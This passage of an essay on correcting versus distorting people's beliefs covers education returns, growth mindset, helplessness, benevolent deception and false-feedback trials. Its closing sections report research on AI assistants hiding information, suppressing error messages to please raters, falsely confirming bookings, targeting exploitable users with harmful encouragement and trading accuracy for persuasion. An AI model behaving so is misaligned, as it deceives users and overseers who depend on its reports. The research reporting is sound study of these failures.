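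Many pupils also overestimate the returns to education. Of the 12 trials that recorded initial beliefs, four found that people mostly underestimated these returns, two found that people mostly overestimated them, and six found a mixture. In one Colombian trial, four in five pupils overestimated what graduates earn. Telling these pupils what graduates actually earn gives them a reason to study less, so judging a programme only by extra enrolment would count an accurate correction as a failure.

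Knowing the truth is harder. A boy needs to know how much more he would earn if he stayed at school. The measured gap is between the earnings of men who stayed and men who left, and those who stayed may have been more able or better connected to begin with. Jensen found that the gap shrank only slightly after adjusting for such differences, and grew when estimated with a method meant to isolate the effect of schooling.

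More recent work is less encouraging. *The Returns to Education* (Clark and Nielsen, 2026) collected 79 estimates of the return to an extra year of school, mostly from reforms that had raised the school-leaving age. The average was 8.2%, but less precise studies reported larger returns, as one would expect if journals rejected imprecise studies that found little. There were also too few negative estimates, given how many lay just above zero. After adjusting for the missing studies, Clark and Nielsen estimated the true return at 0% to 3%.

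The boys in Jensen's study had expected about 2% a year. If the lower range held for them, their guess was about right and the script made their belief less accurate. That range may not apply to them, since a law that keeps reluctant pupils in school for another year may have a different effect from finishing secondary school by choice. Still, a designer who plans to correct a belief about an action's consequences needs an estimate of what the action causes, and a difference between groups may not provide one.

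### Telling people about risks

Risk information also changes what a person expects an action to lead to, but here the outcome is bad. It is most useful when it helps people choose between actions. Jensen cites a trial in Kenya in which Pascaline Dupas told teenage girls the HIV rates for different age groups, which showed that older men were more likely to be infected than boys. The girls could reduce their risk by choosing a different partner. Pregnancies, which Dupas used as a measure of unprotected sex, fell by 28%.

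Accurate information can also encourage a harmful habit. Jensen cites work by Kip Viscusi, who found that people overestimated the risk of lung cancer from smoking and smoked less as a result. Telling them the true risk would correct that belief but also remove one of their reasons not to smoke.

### Growth-mindset programmes

Some pupils doubt that effort can make anyone more able. Psychologists call this a fixed mindset, and the opposite belief a growth mindset. In MDP terms, a pupil with a fixed mindset thinks that studying is unlikely to move her to a state of greater ability. Growth-mindset programmes usually use short readings and writing exercises to teach that the brain develops with practice.

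The best-known large trial covered about 12,500 American pupils in their first year of high school. David Yeager and colleagues reported in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (2019) that an online programme of less than an hour raised lower-achieving pupils' grades by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. The benefit was larger in schools where other pupils approved of taking on difficult work. A trial of teacher training in about 100 English primary schools, published in 2019 by the Education Endowment Foundation, found no gain in literacy or maths. Many teachers in the comparison schools were already familiar with growth mindset, which may have hidden an effect.

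Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne combined 63 studies of growth mindset programmes, covering 97,672 pupils, in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?* (2023). The average effect on academic achievement was 0.05 standard deviations, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for publication bias. In the six highest-quality studies, the average effect was 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers with a financial interest in the programmes reported larger effects than other researchers.

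Jeni Burnette and colleagues, in another meta-analysis published that year, put more weight on the variation between pupils and argued that those at risk of doing badly benefit more. The shoulder example gives some reason to expect this, since a changed belief matters only to people near a threshold. But Macnamara and Burgoyne found no such pattern across studies. In the studies where the programme had changed pupils' mindsets as intended, they found an effect on achievement of only 0.04, which was not significant. If changing the belief improved achievement, these studies should have shown a clearer benefit. A short programme may help some struggling pupils a little, but the evidence that it does so by changing this belief is weak.

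### Learned helplessness as a belief about control

A more general version of the same doubt is the belief that nothing one does makes any difference. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. One group could end each shock by pressing a panel. The other received shocks of the same length but could not end them. The next day, both groups could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most dogs from the second group failed to escape, which the researchers called learned helplessness.

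*A Bayesian formulation of behavioral control* (Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan, 2009) treats helplessness as a prior, an expectation someone holds before having any evidence about a particular situation. A helpless person expects that outcomes in a new situation will depend little on what she does. Huys and Dayan point out that sound reasoning can produce such a prior, since someone who has mostly met situations she couldn't control has grounds to expect more of them.

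A simple measure of how much control a patient thinks she has over her shoulder is

$$C = P(\text{progress} \mid \text{exercise}) - P(\text{progress} \mid \text{skip})$$

For a helpless patient, $C$ is close to zero because she expects no progress whether or not she does her exercises. $C$ is also zero for the patient who credits her recovery to time, but she expects progress either way. Both skip their exercises, but only the first is likely to feel hopeless.

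Feeling helpless can make a person give up before they see evidence that their actions could help. Suppose several treatments haven't worked for a patient, and she is 90% sure that her body doesn't respond to exercise. She thinks a session has a 0.1 chance of working if she is right and a 0.5 chance if she is wrong. Her overall estimate is 0.14, so with three steps to go she quits and learns nothing more about whether exercise works.

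A physiotherapist could instead give her small exercises that show a result the same day. If these have the same chances of working, one success raises her estimate to 0.24, a second to 0.39 and a third to 0.47, which is past the threshold. A failure would lower her estimate. It must be possible for the exercises to fail, because completing a task that anyone can complete, whether or not their body responds to exercise, is no evidence that hers does.

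Therapists use a similar approach for depression. In behavioural activation, a person plans manageable activities and records what follows from them. In cognitive therapy, she examines whether one failure means that every attempt will fail. In Huys and Dayan's terms, both could change her prior, or general expectation about what her actions lead to, as well as her estimate for one activity. To check for a change in the prior, a designer can test whether success in one area raises her expectations in others she has not yet tried. Better mood alone is not enough evidence, because treatment can also improve mood by making activities more enjoyable.

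In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman revised their theory after later work on the brain. They concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that what animals learn is that they have control. This makes experiences of control more important to treatment than arguments against helplessness. It does not justify telling people that they control things they don't, and a patient whose shoulder really doesn't respond needs a different treatment.

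### When the expected consequence is itself a reward

Expected earnings involve both transitions and rewards, because they combine the chance of getting a job with what the job pays. Berry and Coffman (2012) asked about the two separately. People judged quite accurately how wages rise with schooling for those who find work, so a campaign that quoted only wages would have told them what they already knew. But they greatly underestimated the chance of working, especially for the highly educated.

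Money is best treated as part of the state, so learning that graduates earn more changes what a boy expects school to lead to, but not how much he values money. Discomfort can be treated the same way. If a patient learns that soreness usually fades after the third session, her expectations about future states change, but she dislikes soreness as much as before.

| Intervention | What it changes | Classification |
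|---|---|---|
| Telling her that half of all sessions work | Believed chance of progress | Perception |
| Telling her that soreness usually fades | Believed future states | Perception |
| Fitting a brace that makes each session more effective | Real chance of progress | Real task |
| Giving her a badge for each session | Reward | Reward |
| Having a former patient describe playing tennis again | Possibly both her believed chance and how much she wants to recover | Mixed |

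Role models can often change both what people expect an action to lead to and how much they want that outcome. In the Madagascar trial that Evans and Mendez Acosta describe, a visit from a role model who had grown up poor raised poor pupils' test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, while a role model from a rich background had no effect. The pupils may have learned that education can improve the lives of people like them, which is a belief about a transition. They may also have come to want that life more, and test scores can't distinguish between the two effects.

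A designer can tell whether an intervention changes what people expect or what they value by asking them, before and after it, how likely they think the outcome is and how much they would value it. A trial can also give one group only the facts, another only a personal story containing no new facts, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the story alone works as well as the story with the facts, it is probably changing how much people value the outcome.

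An AI system may not make this distinction by itself. In another simulation by Tian and colleagues, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one had room. The robot had this information and steered the person toward wanting that tray. It did so because this reduced its later work, although it was not rewarded for changing the person's mind. The researchers modelled this as a change of goal, but they note that the person's underlying reward could have stayed the same. On that reading, the person always wanted to put the object somewhere with room, and the robot corrected their belief about which tray that was.

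The robot's model doesn't distinguish this person from someone who prefers one tray for a reason the model doesn't include, such as keeping the others free for a colleague, so the robot would steer both in the same way. Until a designer has evidence that only beliefs are changing, it is safer to classify such an intervention as one that also changes what people want.

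## Choosing between correcting a belief and distorting it

Jensen's interviewers tried to correct boys' beliefs about earnings by reading them measured figures. Tian and colleagues also tried to make operators' beliefs about a robot's arm more accurate, but their robot gave a false signal by exaggerating how far the arm drifted. A designer therefore has to check separately whether what the system shows or says is accurate and whether the belief a person forms from it is accurate.

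### Four combinations of signal and belief

| Signal | Resulting belief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | A chart of shoulder mobility that the patient reads correctly |
| False | True | The exaggerated tilt line in Lunar Lander, if players underestimate the tilt they see |
| True | False | An app that reports only the sessions that worked |
| False | False | A virtual reality headset that makes people walk in a circle while they think they are walking straight |

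The headset in the last row slowly rotates the virtual world so that people can explore a large virtual area within a limited physical space. Early tests described in *Using visuo-kinetic virtual reality to induce illusory spinal movement* suggest that a circle 22 metres across is wide enough to keep walkers from noticing the rotation.

Whether an intervention corrects or distorts a belief depends only on how that belief compares with what the person would have believed otherwise. A system can therefore distort a belief without making a false statement. Suppose a patient's sessions each have a 0.3 chance of bringing progress, and she believes this as firmly as if she had seen three sessions in ten succeed. With three steps to go, quitting is the better choice for her. An app then records ten more sessions, three of which work, and tells her only about those three. If she takes them for a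 fair sample, she has now seen six successes in thirteen, and her estimate rises to 0.46. She continues when her estimate is above 0.43, so she carries on with exercises whose burden outweighs their benefit to her.

The same display can also correct one belief and distort another. A player who reads the exaggerated line may learn the craft's real tilt but falsely believe that the line shows it exactly. This mistake does no harm until she has to use a different instrument.

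### The case for benevolent deception

*Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Adar and colleagues point out that deception is common in computer systems, even though designers often repeat the maxim that "good design is honest". They argue that the stigma around deception has led researchers to concentrate on eliminating the malicious kind and ignore the helpful kind. They want principles for using benevolent deception well, and they quote another researcher's view that the goal of the field is to deliver value, whereas older disciplines delivered truth.

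Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* includes some of the hundreds of examples Adar has collected. When electronic telephone exchanges misrouted a call in the 1960s, engineers let it go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message, and most callers assumed they had misdialled. When Netflix's servers fail, the service replaces personal recommendations with popular films. Signs at amusement parks overstate the wait. A care home in Düsseldorf has a bus stop outside that no bus serves. Residents with dementia who set off for a former home wait there until someone invites them back inside.

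Adar separates benevolent from malevolent deception by whether it benefits the user or benefits the system's owner to the user's detriment. The telephone example is hard to classify. An error message would also have made callers redial, without leading them to blame themselves, so the deception mainly protected the telephone company's reputation.

In an interview for Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, Adar said it is questionable for a company to deceive people into being punctual because the company has decided they should be. The deception is more acceptable if the person wants to be punctual and has given permission, but that person then knows about the deception and may have to pretend to believe it. Adar still thinks honesty is generally the best option.

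Some of these cases need no deception. The interview discusses a writer who wanted Google Maps to make her leave earlier, because its estimates for the New York subway didn't allow for delays. An estimate that included the usual delays would make her leave earlier and be more accurate.

Adar's clearest example is a robot for arm rehabilitation. A patient who moved her arm 10 degrees yesterday reaches 10 degrees again today, but the robot shows 9. Knowing that she managed 10 before, she tries harder and reaches 11. Some evidence supports this approach. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (Cruz, Chen and colleagues) cites a study in which a rehabilitation system understated people's effort, which led them to work harder and recover better. In another study it cites, people made better decisions with an adviser that overstated its confidence. If those people tended to underweight good advice, the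 false signal may have brought them closer to the right weight, much as the tilt line was meant to do.

The robot's deception has a drawback that would not show up in a single session. If it always takes off one degree, a patient who reaches 11 sees 10 and thinks she has only matched yesterday. She is then in the same position as the shoulder patient who thought five steps remained when only three did, and quit. The display can discourage her from coming back, even if it makes her push harder during the session. Showing her the true figure at the end would solve this but also reveal the deception.

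A false belief is easier to justify at the bus stop than in a physiotherapy app. The residents may not remember a correction, they have no skill to learn from the stop, and without it the police may have to search for them. Few of the app's users are in that position.

### False step counts for a month

In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) tested false signals in daily life. They analysed results from 162 adults who wore an Apple Watch for five weeks. The participants mostly walked for exercise and had little experience with trackers. The watch showed no step count in the first week. After that, each person was randomly assigned to see one of four things: the true count, a count 40% too low, a count 40% too high, or the true count plus a short course on beliefs about exercise. Someone who walked 7,000 steps would see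 4,200 if their count was lowered and 9,800 if it was raised.

| Average change from the start | True count | Deflated count | Inflated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's activity is adequate (1 to 7) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| Mental health (1 to 5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
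| Steps per day | +211 | 0 | −275 |

Compared with people who saw accurate step counts, those who saw deflated counts had a lower opinion of their activity and reported worse mental health and self-esteem. They ate more high-fat food and less healthy produce, and their blood pressure and heart rate were higher. Negative moods became slightly more frequent, though this was not quite significant (P = 0.07). None of the changes in steps was significant. On this evidence, an app that understated people's activity to motivate them would make them feel worse without making them walk more.

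People who saw inflated step counts did not consider their activity any more adequate than people who saw true counts did, so the trial does not show whether a flattering false belief would have helped. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that 7,000 and 9,800 steps may seem much the same to people who have heard that they should walk 10,000.

The physical effects are the least certain part of the trial. The differences in blood pressure and heart rate only just reached significance (P = 0.048 and 0.049). These were two of 17 outcomes, and the researchers, who describe the study as exploratory, did not adjust for testing so many. Heart rate rose almost as much with inflated counts, which gave people no reason to worry. More than half of the blood pressure gap came from a fall among people who saw true counts.

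Real users would probably discover such a deception more often than the participants did. Zahrt and colleagues excluded 11 people who strongly suspected that someone was manipulating the counts. Seven of them had broken the study's rules by using another tracking app or comparing counts with friends, which ordinary users are free to do.

True counts raised people's opinion of their own activity, which was part of what the inflated counts were supposed to do. This was apparently because people had underestimated how much they walked. The course raised their opinion further. In three short videos and regular exercises, people learned how beliefs about exercise can affect health, and practised counting things like housework as exercise. People who took the course also reported better moods and found everyday tasks easier than people who saw only true counts.

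The course required no false figures, but the researchers measured whether people's beliefs became more favourable without checking whether they became more accurate. Participants walked about 7,000 steps a day, compared with an American average of about 4,800, so a higher opinion of their activity may have been justified. Someone who hardly moves could take the same course, see an accurate step count, and wrongly conclude that it was enough.

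### False feedback about pain and sleep

An earlier study of 24 people with neck pain suggested that showing people a false picture of their movement could change the point at which it starts to hurt. The participants wore a virtual reality headset and turned their heads until they felt pain. They turned about 6% further when the headset showed less rotation than they had made, and about 7% less when it showed more. *Using Visual Feedback Manipulation in Virtual Reality* (Kragting, Schuiling and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with 71 patients. Their total rotation from left to right averaged 114.1 degrees when the headset understated the movement by 20%, 115.0 when it was accurate and 114.6 when it overstated the movement by 20%. The differences were not significant, and how long patients had been in pain made no difference.

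In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) sent people a false sleep score, supposedly calculated from their sleep diaries. Some received 92 out of 100 with a smiling face, and others received 22 with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the score had no significant effect on how much their minds raced before bed or how well they reported sleeping over the following week. However, these people considered themselves good sleepers and saw only one score. In a 2018 study that Robson and colleagues cite, people with insomnia who were falsely told they had slept badly felt sleepier and coped worse during the day than those falsely told they had slept well. False feedback may therefore affect people more if they already worry about their sleep, and such people are likely customers for a sleep app.

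Accurate feedback might help people with insomnia, who often report sleeping less than recordings indicate. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?* sets out a trial in which 90 people with insomnia symptoms receive either their own recordings, with help in understanding the difference, or ordinary advice on sleep habits. But the recording has to be right. Wrist trackers infer sleep from a lack of movement, and *Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia decreases the discrepancy* points out that they can count someone lying awake as asleep. Feedback based on that error would replace the person's true belief with a false one.

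### Placebos without deception

An open-label placebo is a pill that the patient knows has no active ingredient. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues used such pills to test doctors' long-held assumption that placebos work only on patients who think they are taking a real drug. The researchers gave the pills to patients with irritable bowel syndrome and told them that the pills were inert, but that placebos had relieved the condition in earlier trials. After three weeks, 59% of these patients reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who had spent similar time with staff but received no pills.

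The patients knew whether they were taking pills and rated their own symptoms, so some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. A 2025 meta-analysis by Johannes Fendel and colleagues gives some reason for this concern, since open-label placebos had an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations on self-reported outcomes but only 0.09 on objective measures. An open-label placebo may make a patient's pain easier to bear, but these results give designers little reason to expect it to heal an injured shoulder.

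It is also honest only if the explanation is honest. A doctor who tells patients that a pill is made of sugar but is highly effective still gives them a false belief about its effects.

An app can use the same approach with its displays. A tilt line labelled "shown at twice the real angle" magnifies the tilt without misleading players who understand the label. Reddy and colleagues did not test a labelled line. Some players might correct for the magnification and lose its benefit, while others might find small tilts easier to see.

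### What distortion costs in practice

A false signal that produces a true belief does so only while the person keeps misreading it in the same way. Take the player who reads a line at 10 degrees as 5, and so sees 10 when the craft tilts by 5. If practice teaches her to read the line correctly, the exaggerated one makes her believe 10. She doesn't have to improve that much before it becomes a handicap. If she perceives a fraction $r$ of the displayed tilt, her errors with the two lines are

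$$e_{\text{exaggerated}} = |10r-5|, \qquad e_{\text{accurate}} = 5(1-r)$$

and the exaggerated line is worse as soon as $r$ passes two thirds. A designer would see the benefit shrink over several sessions, and then see the player correct too hard.

Adapting to an altered display also causes errors when the display is removed. Prism glasses shift the view to one side, so people who put them on at first point to the wrong side of a target. They adapt within minutes, but when they take the glasses off, they miss on the opposite side. Performance with an altered display can look excellent even if the skill doesn't carry over, so a designer has to test people without the display. Some members of the public also worry that distortion will prevent learning. Cruz and colleagues asked people whether a robot should give false encouragement to an older person learning to sort pills. In the two surveys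 about robots, 86% and 77% of answers were against it. Most objectors feared a dangerous mistake, but in the survey with videos, about a quarter said that the person would not learn the task. When the robot was only playing a board game, answers were close to evenly split. These were opinions about imagined situations, so they can't show how people would react to being deceived themselves.

In most of the studies that Cruz and colleagues cite, people who found out that a robot had deceived them trusted it less and were less willing to use it again, though in one study the discovery made no difference to later interactions. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), which studied vehicle displays that communicate with pedestrians, found that people trusted the display less when they had been told it might deceive them, whether or not it did.

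This also makes true messages less useful. Suppose the shoulder patient thinks there is a 50% chance that she made progress last week. If the app congratulates her after every week of progress and at no other time, a congratulation makes her certain that she progressed. If she learns that it also congratulates her after 40% of the weeks without progress, the same message raises her estimate to only 71%, even when she did progress. A designer might detect this effect if users check the app's figures elsewhere, or if their estimates move less after each message than they used to.

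Finally, mistakes in the system's model of a person can become mistakes in the person's beliefs. In the navigation task from 2020, Reddy and colleagues also tried an assistant that wrongly assumed participants knew where every object was. It kept naming objects that were missing from their maps, and they reached their goals more slowly than with the assistant that had learned what they knew. All of its messages were true, so the mistake mostly just made them useless. A false signal is riskier, because it can create an error. If the tilt assistant doubles the angle for a player who already reads it correctly, the player's reading will be off by 5 degrees. In a trial, some users would then do worse with help than without it, and their mistakes would all lean in the direction of the distortion.

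### Trying the accurate signal first

These costs fall mainly on false signals and false beliefs, so a designer should start with a true signal and move away from it only when there is evidence that it has failed:

1. Check the measurement before correcting the person. If a sleep tracker and a patient disagree, find out which is wrong.
2. Show the true signal, including the unfavourable part, and ask the person what she now believes. Don't infer this from whether she does what the designer hoped.
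3. If she believes the truth and still doesn't act, stop trying to change her belief. She may be in pain, or quitting may be the right choice for her.
4. If she misreads the signal, make it easier to read. Use a larger scale, a comparison with last month or a labelled magnification, or let her practise with feedback.
5. Consider an unlabelled false signal only if she keeps misreading the true one, has no time to learn, and will have the display whenever she needs it. A driver whose video feed keeps freezing meets these conditions better than a patient who has to exercise at home for months.
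6. Measure how this particular person misreads the signal, and choose the alteration that makes her belief most accurate. An average for all users will mislead some of them.
7. Keep testing her with the accurate display. When she does as well with it as with the altered one, remove the alteration.

If the only version that works leaves the person with a false belief, whether through false figures or selected true ones, the procedure gives no reason to use it. The designer would need a separate argument that the deception does not wrong the person, and evidence that it helps. The trial of inflated step counts found very little evidence of benefit.

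## Setting an objective that does not reward distortion

Someone who writes every message by hand can follow a procedure like that one, but a system that learns which messages to send is trained to increase a score, called its objective. If giving people false beliefs raises that score, the system will tend to learn to do so, even if no one wanted it to.

### An app that earns points for attendance

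Suppose each session has only a 0.3 chance of moving the shoulder patient one step forward. With three steps to go, continuing is worth −2.23 to her, so by her own standards she should stop. Her app earns a point for each session she completes. It earns nothing if she believes the true figure, because she quits, but she continues if she believes the chance is above 0.43. Three steps take ten sessions on average at the true odds, so the app then earns about ten points.

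The app can learn this without any concept of lying. It might start by quoting random odds between 0.2 and 0.6 and recording what patients do next. Patients who see 0.5 or 0.6 turn up and those who see 0.3 don't, so the learning algorithm quotes high figures more often. A company that compared versions of its app and kept the one with the highest attendance would end up with the same messages without machine learning. Shin and colleagues' simulated app, which had the same kind of reward, inflated some users' accurate beliefs.

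A trial could easily miss the problem, because attendance rises whether the app helps or harms patients. If the true chance is 0.5 and patients think it is 0.3, the same app helps them by getting them to exercise, since continuing is worth +0.95. Attendance rises more among the patients whom the app harms, because they need ten sessions on average to recover and the others need six.

An app that earned points for accurate beliefs would tell the first group 0.3, and they would stop.

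### When an assistant with the right goal still hides information

Attendance is a poor substitute for what the patient wants, but giving the assistant exactly her goals wouldn't completely remove the problem. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward depends on. In the partially observable version, each of them may see only part of the world.

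An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and on immediate rewards, but would have given the person a more informative observation. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state. In symbols, there is a rule $F$ such that

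$$X \sim P(\cdot \mid s)\;\Rightarrow\; F(X)\sim \hat P(\cdot \mid s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

where $P$ is the fuller signal and $\hat P$ the poorer one. A chart of all the patient's weeks is more informative than one that leaves out the bad weeks, because anyone can delete the bad weeks but nobody can restore them.

Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for what is missing. She will be less certain, but her probabilities can still be well calibrated. A patient who doesn't know how her app selects information can't allow for what it leaves out.

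They identified three incentives for a well-meaning assistant to interfere. One is to pass on private information. For example, a user lists the available versions of a piece of software, only some of which work with the rest of her system. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can't tell her and can only remove versions from the list, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Whatever she then picks will work, even if she doesn't realise any are missing.

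This incentive disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't. It also disappears if the assistant can send her unlimited messages, because it could then show her the whole list and mark the versions that work. The proof assumes that messages take none of her time and that she understands them. A physiotherapy app with forty exercises on file and a small screen doesn't meet these conditions.

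A shortened list leaves the user worse informed if she doesn't know the rule for shortening it. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns which ones work, which she could not have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, assuming that the person knows the assistant's policy. They proved that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, with no interference of this kind. Roughly, this is because the person can always ignore extra information and act as she would have without it, so the information need not make the pair worse off.

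The policy-level theorem gives designers a reason to publish the rule an app uses to filter. If a patient knows that the app leaves out exactly the exercises her surgeon has ruled out, she can infer from an exercise's absence that she shouldn't do it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy, and it assumes that the person acts optimally.

An assistant can also have an incentive to distort what a person sees in order to learn what she prefers. Suppose it will later have to pick a computer for a user and doesn't know whether she wants one built for graphics processors. She is now choosing between two ordinary machines, so her choice reveals only which brand of processor she likes. If the assistant falsely presents one of them as a graphics machine, it can learn from her choice whether she wants one, which helps it serve her interests in later decisions.

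The user could make this trick unnecessary by using her choice as a code, picking machine 1 if she wants graphics processors and machine 2 if she doesn't. Few people would do this, since it requires an agreement in advance and might mean taking the machine they like less. The assistant also has no incentive to use the trick if the user can tell it what she prefers. Messages from the assistant to the user don't help, because the assistant is the one that lacks information.

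Later theory gives some idea of how much an agreed code helps. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. It guarantees a limit on how far their result per round falls below about 63% of the best possible. Reducing that limit to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds if they agree beforehand how the person's actions translate into assistant policies, and about 10,000 times as many if they don't.

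Influencing people to reveal their goals makes more sense when they have a reason to keep quiet. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses a game of hide and seek in which the seeker knows the hider's possible routes but not which one the hider has chosen, and the players may not discuss their strategies. A physiotherapy app has less need for this kind of influence because it can ask users about their goals.

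The remaining incentive is to help a person avoid mistakes. A user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing to her, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual gives the exact values. A short summary tells her only which setting is better, so she expects the better one to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses noisily and makes fewer mistakes when the difference in value looks larger. With their noise parameter set to 1, the results are as follows.

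| What she reads | Gap she sees | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the gap is small | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the gap is large | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual averages 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by giving her the summary. This incentive disappears if she chooses without error, because both documents are then worth 4. It can remain when neither side has any private information, and her knowing the assistant's policy doesn't remove it. Emmons and colleagues proved that for any noisy chooser, however reliable, there is a game in which the assistant has a reason to interfere even at the policy level.

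This result depends heavily on the model of human error. The simulated user gets careless when she knows the choice hardly matters, and the summary does better because it hides that information. Someone who read the manual, noted which setting was better and used it would do at least as well, but the model doesn't allow for that behavior.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. She could see one attribute of every product, and the assistant could see another attribute of some of them. The assistant could communicate only by hiding products. When it had no private information, hiding anything made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to the point where the user lost too much of the information only she had. If she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which made the choice for her. An assistant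 that underestimates its user's competence will therefore hide too much, even if it understands her goals perfectly.

### What systems learn from people's ratings

An assistance game rewards the assistant for what actually happens to the person. Developers of language models more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward depends on what human raters think happened. The raters compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training pushes the language model toward outputs with high predicted ratings.

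The difference can reverse an assistant's behaviour. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, so her average reward is 0.5. An assistant that shares her reward therefore turns logging on.

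In a similar installation task, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, showed that an assistant trained on ratings can learn to suppress error messages. If the rater sees an empty log and isn't suspicious enough, she rates it above a log with an error in it. They write the rater's estimate of an outcome as

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec o)}\big[G(\vec s\,')\big]$$

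where $\vec s$ is what happened, $\vec o$ is what she saw of it, $B$ is what she believes happened and $G$ is the true total reward. RLHF maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

Lang and colleagues define two faults that can result, both relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the assistant looks better to the rater and she overestimates it more. In overjustification, the assistant gives up real reward to stop her underestimating it. A PhD student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that when events fully determine what the rater sees, a policy that looks best to her but isn't truly best has at least one of these faults compared with any truly best policy that doesn't also look best.

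The kind of distortion an assistant learns depends partly on how suspicious its rater is. It learns to hide errors if she assumes that silence means success, and to produce long logs she doesn't want to read if she assumes that silence means nothing was done. A physiotherapy app that learned from weekly ratings could similarly skip the chart after a bad week or send far too many charts.

Experiments from the same year found such behaviour in trained models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, giving them 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers about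 24 points more often and wrong programs about 18 points more often. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. One model learned to falsely confirm bookings when the booking tool failed. In therapy-style conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

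Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A rule against false statements would not catch this. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour and sometimes improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

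The models in both studies are far out of date, so the percentages don't describe current systems. Williams and colleagues also relied on simulated users, some of whom they designed to be easy to exploit. Later experiments with newer models and real people provide better evidence that objectives can produce inaccuracy nobody asked for.

### Training for persuasion

The largest of these is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models, including some of the most advanced available in May 2025. The researchers told the models which position to argue for, measured how far people's opinions moved, and checked 466,769 factual claims.

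Researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training on openly available models. In one, a reward model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the person's view, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. In the other, the models learned to imitate 9,000 conversations that had already proved persuasive. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't significantly increase persuasion. Persuasion training therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate, and in these tests accuracy fell only when the system chose replies by their predicted effect on the listener.

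The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, true or false, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 6 claims and 16% on average. That means roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one. But the false claims may not have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

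The reward model scored only changes in opinion, so a false claim scored as high as a true one if it was equally persuasive. The same would apply to an app that chose its messages by how much they increased a patient's willingness to exercise. The study measured how accurate the models' claims were and how far people came to agree with a political position, but not how many of the false claims people believed.

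### Rewarding accurate beliefs

The obvious remedy is to reward the app for making the patient's beliefs accurate, but the details can undo it. Suppose the app quotes a chance $r$, she believes it, and after each session the app loses $(r-y)^2$ points, where $y$ is 1 if the session brought progress and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is $p$, the average loss per session is

$$(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

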